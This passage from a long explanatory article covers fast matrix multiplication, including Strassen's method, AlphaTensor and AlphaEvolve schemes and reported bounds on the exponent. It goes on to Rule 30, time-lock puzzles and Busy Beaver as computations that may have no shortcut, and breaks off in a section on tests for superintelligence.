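The first row of the product is then (m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₃ + m₅), and the second is (m₂ + m₄, m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆). If a to h are the numbers 1 to 8, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which agrees with 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

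The method needs 18 additions instead of four, so it is useless for a single pair of 2×2 matrices. But the formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they still work if each letter stands for a block of a larger matrix. A program can divide each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks by the same method, and repeat this until the blocks are single numbers.

Each doubling of the matrix size n then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. Multiplying two n×n matrices therefore takes 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.807, compared with n³ for the school method. A 4096×4096 matrix can be halved twelve times, so the school method needs 8^12 multiplications, about 69 billion, while Strassen's needs 7^12, about 13.8 billion, or about a fifth as many.

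The additions reduce this saving. Recursion down to single numbers takes about 83 billion additions, against 69 billion for the school method, so the total number of operations falls by only 30%. Switching to the school method for 8×8 blocks cuts the total by about 61%. On real hardware, moving data and controlling rounding errors reduce the gain further. As n grows, though, the additions affect only the constant factor in the operation count, so theorists count only multiplications.

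Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that 2×2 matrices can't be multiplied with only six multiplications, but a scheme for larger matrices could still beat Strassen's. A scheme that multiplies k×k matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log k when it can be applied recursively to blocks. For 3×3 matrices, r would have to be 21 or less to beat Strassen. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, a dataset of such schemes from November 2026, still consists of schemes with 23 multiplications.

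### A search with an automatic score

In 2×2 matrix multiplication, the two inputs and the output have four entries each. A 4 × 4 × 4 cube of numbers, called a tensor, can record the whole problem. It has a 1 wherever the product of two input entries is part of an output entry and a 0 everywhere else, for a total of eight 1s.

A single multiplication, such as (a + d)(e + h), also defines a cube once we choose how much of its result to add to each output. A scheme with seven multiplications is a set of seven of these simple cubes that add up to the original one. Finding the fewest multiplications therefore means splitting the original cube, or tensor, into as few simple cubes as possible. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* states the 4×4 problem this way and doesn't count additions or multiplications by fixed constants.

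The 4×4 tensor has 4,096 entries, and a scheme with 48 multiplications is a list of 2,304 coefficients. A computer can check the list almost instantly by adding up the 48 cubes of numbers it describes and comparing the sum with the tensor. The score is the number of multiplications, so nobody has to judge whether a proposal is promising.

Finding a good list is much harder. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1099 lists to try. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that finding the smallest decomposition of a tensor is NP-hard in general. Searching for a shortcut can therefore be a hard computation itself, although a search can use the many symmetries of matrix multiplication tensors.

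### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In 2022 Google DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game. Its system, AlphaTensor, started with the full tensor and subtracted one simple cube at each move, trying to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. As *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* explains, one neural network suggested likely moves and another predicted the final score, much as in AlphaGo.

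AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method applied twice needs 49. But the scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in this arithmetic, so unwanted terms can cancel in ways that fail for ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, searches over programs instead of moves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

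1. A person supplies a starting program, some instructions and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores results.
2. The system chooses earlier programs that scored well and includes them in a prompt to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores what it produces.
5. The best correct programs go into a database for later rounds. The system keeps different types of program so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

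For matrix multiplication, the evolving program is itself a search method for tensor decompositions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a "meta-search". It can still work when most of the language model's proposals are useless, because the evaluator needs little computation to discard them.

AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, which lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. According to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, members of a forum for the proof checker Lean checked the scheme by expanding its formulas with algebra software. The table compares this result with others.

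| Year | Found by | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | Any numbers, and blocks |
| 1970 | Abraham Waksman | 46 | Numbers whose order can be swapped, so not blocks |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers, and blocks of them |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Also without complex numbers |

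Waksman's method uses fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's, but it cannot be applied recursively to blocks because it requires that the order of factors not matter, and for matrices it usually does. AlphaEvolve's scheme also works for real matrices, but it uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones. Within months, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a variant that avoids complex multiplications, which is listed in the University of Lille's online catalogue. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas et al., 2026) then gave a version with smaller rounding errors.

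For 4096×4096 matrices, applying a 48-multiplication scheme recursively through six levels takes 12.2 billion multiplications, 12% fewer than Strassen's method. Additions would again offset part of this small saving.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported savings in its own computing from other uses of AlphaEvolve. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Better code made one matrix operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That code divides the matrices into pieces that suit the chip better and does not use the 48-multiplication scheme. These are the company's own measurements, but they show that a search with an automatic score can save money without finding a shortcut in the sense used for ciphers or factoring.

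### Small schemes since AlphaEvolve

Much simpler programs have also found many new schemes. A flip graph search starts from a correct scheme and makes random changes that keep it correct. Suppose two multiplications share a factor L, with L × R contributing to one set of outputs and L × S to another. The search can replace L × R with L × (R + S), then subtract the unwanted L × S from the first set of outputs. The number of multiplications stays the same, but two multiplications in the new scheme may be similar enough to merge. If the search gets stuck, it can temporarily add a multiplication to reach other schemes.

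With this method, *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reduced the number of multiplications for 79 matrix shapes. One scheme multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.805. In June, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reported 23 more schemes with exponents below Strassen's, for a total of 52.

In August 2026, the best known algorithm for multiplying ordinary 4×4 matrices still needed 48 multiplications, and Epoch AI listed 47 over the complex numbers as an open challenge. Epoch AI warns that someone might meet the challenge just by using more computing power, without learning anything about why the algorithm works.

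### The exponent for enormous matrices

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows under the best possible methods as n becomes arbitrarily large. It is at least 2 because a program has to produce all n² entries of the output. For decades no larger lower bound was known, and *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) reports that many researchers optimistically conjectured that ω equals 2.

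| Date | Upper bound on ω | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1986 | 2.48 | Strassen, with the laser method |
| 1987 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent* |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's internal model |

Almost all the progress between 1986 and August 2026 used the laser method. It starts with a different tensor that takes little computation, and shows that many copies of this tensor together contain large matrix multiplications. Choosing which parts of the copies to keep is an optimisation problem with many variables. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) improved the solution by having AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimisation program. Each version of the program ran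 for about five hours on one graphics chip. A separate program then confirmed the resulting bound on the exponent in exact arithmetic.

That work lowered the exponent by 0.00016. Mathematicians had already proved that the usual form of the laser method could not get below 2.3078, so optimising it could not have reached 2.25. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the laser-method bound by another 0.000018. OpenAI's proof, in a manuscript dated 2 October, took a different approach and lowered the exponent by about 0.12.

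The proof starts from polynomials, which can be multiplied efficiently. The school method needs four multiplications for two polynomials with two coefficients each, but three are enough. Karatsuba's method for multiplying numbers uses the same trick. The hard part was turning efficient polynomial products into matrix products.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of the key step that needs only school algebra. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Instead of multiplying A by each, they multiply it by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where the factor z shifts every coefficient by one place. If they shift the results to line up and add them, the middle terms cancel:

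(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + ... = AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎

Here c is the number of differences. AP₁ appears at one end, and the other products follow from it by subtraction, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. If c is large enough, the two ends also have an empty gap between them, where the method places part of one further product. In exchange, each difference needs one extra coefficient.

The gain from a single step is small, but Pass repeats it in many variables at once, which eventually gives a scheme like Strassen's for a fixed, very large block size. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

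(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

If c is 10, this is 2.367, which is below the laser method's record. If c is 100, it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

If the method took exactly n^2.25 multiplications, it would need only about 134 million for 4096×4096 matrices, a hundredth as many as Strassen's algorithm. But Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The laser-method algorithms are impractical for the same reason. The lower exponent is therefore almost irrelevant to matrices of ordinary size, for which saving one multiplication in 49 is still worth more.

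The upper bound has been derived several times, so an error in it is unlikely. OpenAI's original proof covered only complex numbers and showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. Pass constructed them explicitly for whole-number matrices. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) give versions that cover every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

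Amanov and colleagues also found a nearly optimal method for multiplying some long, thin matrices. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes n^5 multiplications with the standard method and only slightly more than n^4 with the new one. That is close to the minimum, because the output has n^4 entries.

The proof came from an internal OpenAI model that seems to have had little help. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and released 722 manuscripts. It later withdrew three, all from a group without Lean proofs. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

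### A claimed limit on the exponent

Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the steps in OpenAI's October proof can give an exponent below 2.25. This left open whether a completely different method could. On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page manuscript claiming that no method can, and that ω is therefore exactly 9/4.

The claimed theorem is that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines a proof by contradiction. The proof uses an apparently unrelated task, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated entry. Multiplying matrices with an exponent below 9/4 would make this task easier than an established lower bound allows.

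At publication, OpenAI had not announced any independent review. Mediafax reports that the company warned that its manuscripts were raw research material and that some could contain errors. The version of the theorem verified in Lean is narrower, covering only methods that never divide. This gap is probably not serious for real and complex numbers, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications in problems of this kind. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Scott Aaronson presumes that proofs from these companies are correct until someone shows otherwise, because they come with Lean certificates. That is a reasonable starting point, but the lower bound has much less support than the upper bound, which several groups of mathematicians have rederived.

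If the proof is right, the researchers who expected ω to equal 2 overestimated how fast matrix multiplication could be. Kolmogorov had made the opposite mistake about integer multiplication. Both guesses were based on little evidence.

The limit would apply to a superintelligence too, but at practical sizes it doesn't rule out large improvements. For 4096×4096 matrices, the theorem requires at least 67 million multiplications, about a two-hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. Nobody knows where the best practical method lies between these numbers. The theorem also covers only methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations, so it would not apply to a program that packs several small whole numbers into one long number and separates the digits afterwards.

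On the same day, OpenAI claimed a similar pair of results for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Root.cz reports that the new method reduces the work from n log n to about n√log n, and that a proof shows no method using linear operations can do better. For a million data points, replacing log₂ n with its square root would reduce the work by a factor of about 4.5 at most, and by less if the new method has a larger constant factor.

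### Proofs that other problems lack good shortcuts

AlphaEvolve has also helped to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. MAX-4-CUT is the task of colouring the points of a network with four colours so that as many links as possible join points of different colours, and MAX-3-CUT is the same task with three colours. Finding the best colouring is NP-hard, so researchers study how close to the best a fast method can get.

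Håstad had proved that certain systems of equations are NP-hard to satisfy even approximately. Researchers transfer this result to colouring by replacing each equation with a small network, called a gadget, that allows a better colouring when the equation holds. A fast method for finding good colourings would then find good solutions to the equations. The hardness result is stronger when the gadget creates a larger difference in colouring quality between equations that hold and equations that fail.

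Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for gadgets and scored each by the hardness result it implied. For MAX-4-CUT, the best gadget implies that guaranteeing more than about 98.7% of the optimum is NP-hard, a slight improvement on the earlier 98.8%. Their gadget for MAX-3-CUT did not improve on a result from 2012.

*Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (Ni, 2026) has since lowered the figures much further, to 95.7% for four colours and 93.1% for three. Ni's gadgets have at most six extra points, and careful use of an older technique was already enough to reach 96.5% for four colours. AlphaEvolve's result was new but not close to the best available. Ni also proved that, under the strongest analysis that treats Håstad's theorem as a black box, no gadget of this kind can do better than 93.1% for three colours. The best known fast method for three colours guarantees only about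 83.6%, so the true limit could be anywhere between those two figures. All these hardness results assume that P differs from NP.

AI systems have quickly become much better at proving lower bounds. *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* describes work from September 2025 in which Rybin had to restrict the kinds of algorithm under study and guide the models towards a proof. By August 2026, an OpenAI model had proved a new lower bound for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix.

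The permanent closely resembles a more familiar quantity, the determinant. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13×13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination gives the determinant of an n×n matrix in roughly n³ steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

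OpenAI's August result showed that computing the permanent takes at least on the order of n² log log n arithmetic operations, barely more than the n² needed to read the matrix. Aaronson was still more excited by it than by any of the model's other results. In November, the claimed proofs that VP differs from VNP went much further. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's paper claims that the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial.

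Anthropic published its proof about six hours before OpenAI, and parts of the two proofs differ, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Two different arguments that Lean accepts are better evidence than one, but experts still have to confirm that the statements checked in Lean match the original conjecture.

No comparable proof exists for P versus NP. РБК-Україна reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford University thinks the new results might bring researchers closer to one, although such a proof would probably need new approaches. Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

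## Rule 30, time-lock puzzles and Busy Beaver: computations that may have no shortcut

Matrix multiplication had a shortcut that nobody noticed until 1969. For some other computations, running every step seems to be the only way to get the answer. Three well-studied examples are a pattern-making rule called Rule 30, puzzles designed to take decades to solve, and the Busy Beaver problem of finding how long a small program can run before it stops.

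### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update at once. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. If both are white, it copies its left-hand neighbour. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) gives this as a formula:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

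Here black is 1, white is 0, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. These are the first eight rows from a single black cell, with # for black:

```
row 0    .......#.......
row 1    ......###......
row 2    .....##..#.....
row 3    ....##.####....
row 4    ...##..#...#...
row 5    ..##.####.###..
row 6    .##..#....#..#.
row 7    ##.####..######
```

The central column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern. According to MathWorld, early versions of the software Mathematica used the rule to generate random integers.

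Stephen Wolfram uses such patterns to illustrate computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than running it step by step.

A similar rule, Rule 90, is reducible. Each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours in the previous row, and a single black cell grows into a pattern of nested triangles. The cell x places right of centre in row n is black if k = (n + x)/2 is a whole number and every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. In row 6 (110 in binary), the cell two places right of centre has k = 4 (100), so it is black. For a cell in the trillionth row, this means comparing about 40 binary digits instead of filling in a trillion rows.

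Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30's central column. Working row by row, finding the nth cell takes about n²/2 cell updates, even if one skips cells that cannot affect it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, set three questions about the column:

1. Does it ever start repeating?
2. Do black and white cells become equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

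The third question sets a weaker condition than strict irreducibility. A method that took n^1.5 steps would be much faster than working row by row, but it would not settle the question. A method like Rule 90's, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits in n, would show that the answer is no.

### What is proven about Rule 30

Some parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. The second cell from the right-hand edge alternates between black and white from row 1 onwards. Other diagonals near that edge also repeat, and *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) reports computing 121 of them down to row 2^40, about a trillion. These shortcuts don't help with the central column, which gets further from the edge with every row.

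On the first question, Erica Jen proved that if the pattern starts with finitely many black cells, at most one column can eventually settle into a cycle. Her theorem doesn't rule out the central column. *Finite Configurations* shows that no column can stay one colour forever from such a start, unless every cell starts white, but the central column could still settle into a longer cycle.

For the second question, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the first billion central cells. A billion tosses of a fair coin would be at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the count gives no reason to suspect a bias. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) has a theorem that each central cell is black with probability exactly one half if coin tosses decide the starting row. Its proof relies on a lemma that is false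 as stated, because a coin toss XORed with itself always gives 0. But the theorem is correct, because the leftmost starting cell that can affect a central cell does so only through XORs. Changing that starting cell therefore always changes the central cell, whatever the other starting cells are. The theorem doesn't apply to a start with a single black cell, which involves no chance.

Little is known about the third question. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers the simplest kind of shortcut, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n and outputs the nth cell. It shows from the first 131,072 cells that any such machine that reads the last digit first needs at least 8,191 states, which rules out only very small machines of one type.

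The same paper, from September 2026, states that its results do not answer Wolfram's questions. Elementary CA Zoo's anonymous page *Rule 30 · randomness · pseudorandom number generation* lists the prizes as $10,000 each and all three questions as unproven. The self-published paper *Rule 30 Resolved* claimed a solution in March 2026, but specialists writing later that year still treated the questions as open.

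A proposed shortcut would be easy to test against the billion known cells, so an AI system could search for one by scoring candidates automatically, as AlphaEvolve did for matrix multiplication schemes. Proving that no shortcut exists would be much harder, since it requires a lower bound on the computation that any possible method needs.

### Time-lock puzzles

In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed puzzles that take a long time to solve for everyone except the person who makes them. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get a number n, and chooses a number of steps t. The solver starts with 2 and, at each of the t steps, squares the current number and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The solver can use the final remainder, written 2^(2^t) mod n, to unlock a hidden message.

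If n is 253 and t is 10, the successive remainders are:

2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

Extra processors barely help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, compares this to asking whether two women can have a baby in 4.5 months. Processors can share the work within a single squaring, but the speedup is limited. By contrast, a million machines can divide the search for a cipher's key, each trying a millionth of the keys.

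Someone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can take a shortcut, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. They can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder on division by 220, which is 144. Since 144 is 128 + 16, they then need only the remainder of 2^128 × 2^16. The list above gives the remainders of these two powers as 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which leaves a remainder of 71 on division by 253.

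This saves only two multiplications in the small example, but the saving grows with t. Rivest's best-known puzzle has an n of about 2,048 bits and a t of about 80 trillion. Someone who knows the factors of n can replace the 80 trillion squarings with a few thousand.

### The 35-year puzzle

Rivest published that puzzle in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and chose t so that solving it would take about 35 years. The laboratory planned to open a time capsule when someone solved it. According to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, the capsule held 50 items from contributors such as Bill Gates and Tim Berners-Lee.

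Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. The hidden text began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!". According to Hackaday's *MIT Cryptographers Are No Match For A Determined Belgian* (2019), he used one core of an ordinary Intel i7 processor and the GNU Multiple Precision library, free software for calculating with long numbers. The computation ran for three and a half years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

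Fabrot did all 80 trillion squarings, without a shortcut, at about 720,000 a second. Rivest's plan had assumed about 3,000 a second in 1999, rising roughly 65-fold by 2034, so Fabrot's rate was about 240 times the 1999 figure. Most of this gain probably came from hardware. His processor ran about eight times as many cycles per second as a fast desktop chip of 1999, and handling 64 bits at a time instead of 32 cuts the number of small multiplications to a quarter. Together these changes account for a factor of about 30. Better software and other improvements in chips would explain the remaining factor of eight. These estimates are rough, but they show that Rivest was right about the number of steps and underestimated how fast each could be done.

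A rival team led by Simon Peffers was only days behind. It had started about two months earlier with a chip programmed specially for squaring, which ran about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. Rivest then issued a new puzzle meant to last at least another 15 years.

A superintelligence could probably design faster chips, but it could not divide the squarings among them. Even at one squaring per nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres, the 1999 puzzle would take about 22 hours. Finding the two primes would be a much better approach. *Time Capsule* (goulov and ice, 2019) describes doing this in a hacking contest, where the puzzle used an n that was easy to factor. The contest page records 120 solutions.

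Schmeh, a historian of codes, says in *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (2019) that there is no known way to solve the original puzzle faster than by squaring in sequence. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev gave this some theoretical support in 2020 by proving that any method that speeds up repeated squaring using only ordinary arithmetic on the remainders could also be used to factor n. Like the lower bound for sorting by comparisons, their theorem does not cover methods that use other operations, such as operations on the digits. A fast factoring method or a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would defeat the puzzle.

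### Busy Beaver

Anyone can calculate in advance how long the work will take in the first two examples, but Busy Beaver is about programs whose running time is unknown.

The programs are Turing machines, which move along an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes before stopping, if the tape starts with only 0s and machines that never stop don't count. This two-state machine holds the record for its size:

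| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

Starting in state A, it writes four 1s and stops after six steps, so S(2) is 6.

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver problem in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute. A program that could calculate S(n) for every n could also decide whether any given machine eventually stops. It would run an n-state machine for S(n) steps, and any machine still running after that would never stop. But Turing had proved that no single program can decide this for all machines.

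People can still find particular values, such as S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

### The five-state proof

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record required showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how bbchallenge, an online collaboration that began in 2022, did this. Most of its contributors had no academic post. In 2024 an anonymous member, mxdys, completed a proof that the checking program Coq accepted.

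There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but ignoring duplicates and unused instructions leaves 181,385,789. A simple check that ran each one for at most 130 steps settled about 97% of these. For most of the rest, programs looked for a set of tape patterns that included the starting one, that the machine could never leave, and that contained no pattern on which it would stop. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever.

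Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Running it that far at 10^21 steps a second would take about 10^23 years. Members of the collaboration instead worked out rules that skip over long stretches of its behaviour. A particular machine may therefore have an enormous shortcut, even though no method works for every machine.

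### Six states

The six-state value is far larger. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* reports that in 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that stops after more than 10↑↑15 steps. That number is a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Proving that the machine stops required rules that skip over most of its steps.

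According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, mxdys's list still had 1,303 unsettled six-state machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. The full enumeration contains about 33 billion machines.

Some of the remaining machines encode hard mathematical questions. One, called Antihydra, follows the rule "if x is even, replace it with 3x/2, and if x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2". Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops only if the list at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Even and odd numbers seem to appear about equally often, so Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that it ever stops at about 5 in 10^224,394,395. This estimate treats the numbers as random, and nobody has proved that the machine runs forever. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem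 about another simple rule for even and odd numbers.

### What AI has contributed

Blanchard and colleagues say they used no AI code completion in the five-state Coq proof, and used AI mainly to study the proof and prepare the paper. For six states, bbchallenge reports much more AI help, especially with the last thousand or so machines.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge reported that a system based on Gemini had found rules describing 11 six-state machines with no published analysis. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), the system simulated the machines, looked for repeating structures, proposed rules and proved them in Lean. For 15 machines that people had already studied, it found new proofs of rules or faster methods of analysis.

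The system found rules that let a program skip many steps at once, but they don't show whether any of the 11 machines stops. Like Antihydra, each machine reduces to a simple arithmetic process with an unknown outcome.

AI has also helped with variants of Busy Beaver. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with helping to find a tentative record of 31,957,632 steps for size-21 programs in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions.

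Researchers had built a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. If the proof is correct, the machine never stops. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the Lean version the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, had not finished its official verification by 2 December, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

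If the proof is right, the 744-state machine never stops. Running it could never have shown this, because even after a trillion years it might still stop.

### Why a superintelligence could never settle every case

That result covers only one 744-state machine, and the value of S(744) depends on all of them. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory that underlie most of mathematics, and stops only if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, and therefore cannot prove the value of S(748). Researchers have proposed versions with 636 and 432 states. If either is correct, ZF cannot prove the value of S(744) either.

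A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms. Some known ones imply that ZF is consistent, so they would settle whether the 748-state machine halts. But the same problem would arise for a machine with more states that searches for contradictions in the stronger axioms. Any fixed, consistent list of axioms of this kind can prove only finitely many Busy Beaver values.

Choosing new axioms by a program would not avoid this limit, because Turing proved that no program can correctly settle every case. This applies to a superintelligence that runs as a program, but it could still settle many more cases than people have, perhaps including Antihydra. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, but they present this as part of a tradition of such predictions, and the earlier ones about four and five states were wrong.

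### Three meanings of "no shortcut"

"No shortcut" means something different for each of these computations. Busy Beaver provably has no general method, so greater intelligence cannot find one, although individual machines can still have shortcuts. A time-lock puzzle has a shortcut for anyone who knows the secret primes, and keeping it from everyone else depends on factoring remaining hard. People have not yet found a shortcut for Rule 30's central column, but one may exist.

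Beliefs based on failed searches can be overturned quickly. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that his first reaction to October's claimed refutation was surprise.

There is also no general test for whether a shortcut exists. *The Structure of Opacity* bases this on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether a much faster one would produce the same results. A superintelligence that failed to find a Rule 30 shortcut would have evidence that none exists, but it would need a proven lower bound on the computation time to be sure.

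## Tests that claim to measure superintelligence

If no general method can show whether a computation has a shortcut, it is difficult to measure how well an AI system finds shortcuts. But researchers have proposed several tests meant to detect superintelligence or to rank systems beyond human level. Two tests from 2026 calculate a problem's difficulty from a mathematical theory instead of from how well people do on it.

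### Difficulty that does not depend on people

On an ordinary exam, a question counts as hard if few of the people who take the exam answer it correctly. Two systems that answer every question correctly get the same mark, even if their abilities are very different. Harder questions could distinguish between them, but only if the examiners can still mark the answers.

Comparing a system directly with people would also be impractical as a routine test. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years.

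The difficulty therefore has to come from the problem, which is possible because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's Kt

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because very few sequences of that length can be printed by a much shorter program. Changing the programming language changes these values by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

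No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for all data. To be sure that no shorter program prints a sequence, one would have to know which of the shorter programs ever stop, as with Busy Beaver. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, includes it:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that print x

For example, two programs could produce the same 1,000 neighbouring cells from the trillionth row of Rule 90, the pattern of nested triangles. One fills in every row up to the trillionth, and the other uses the shortcut of comparing binary digits. The first program might be 200 bits long and the second 240, because it has to contain the shortcut.

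| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
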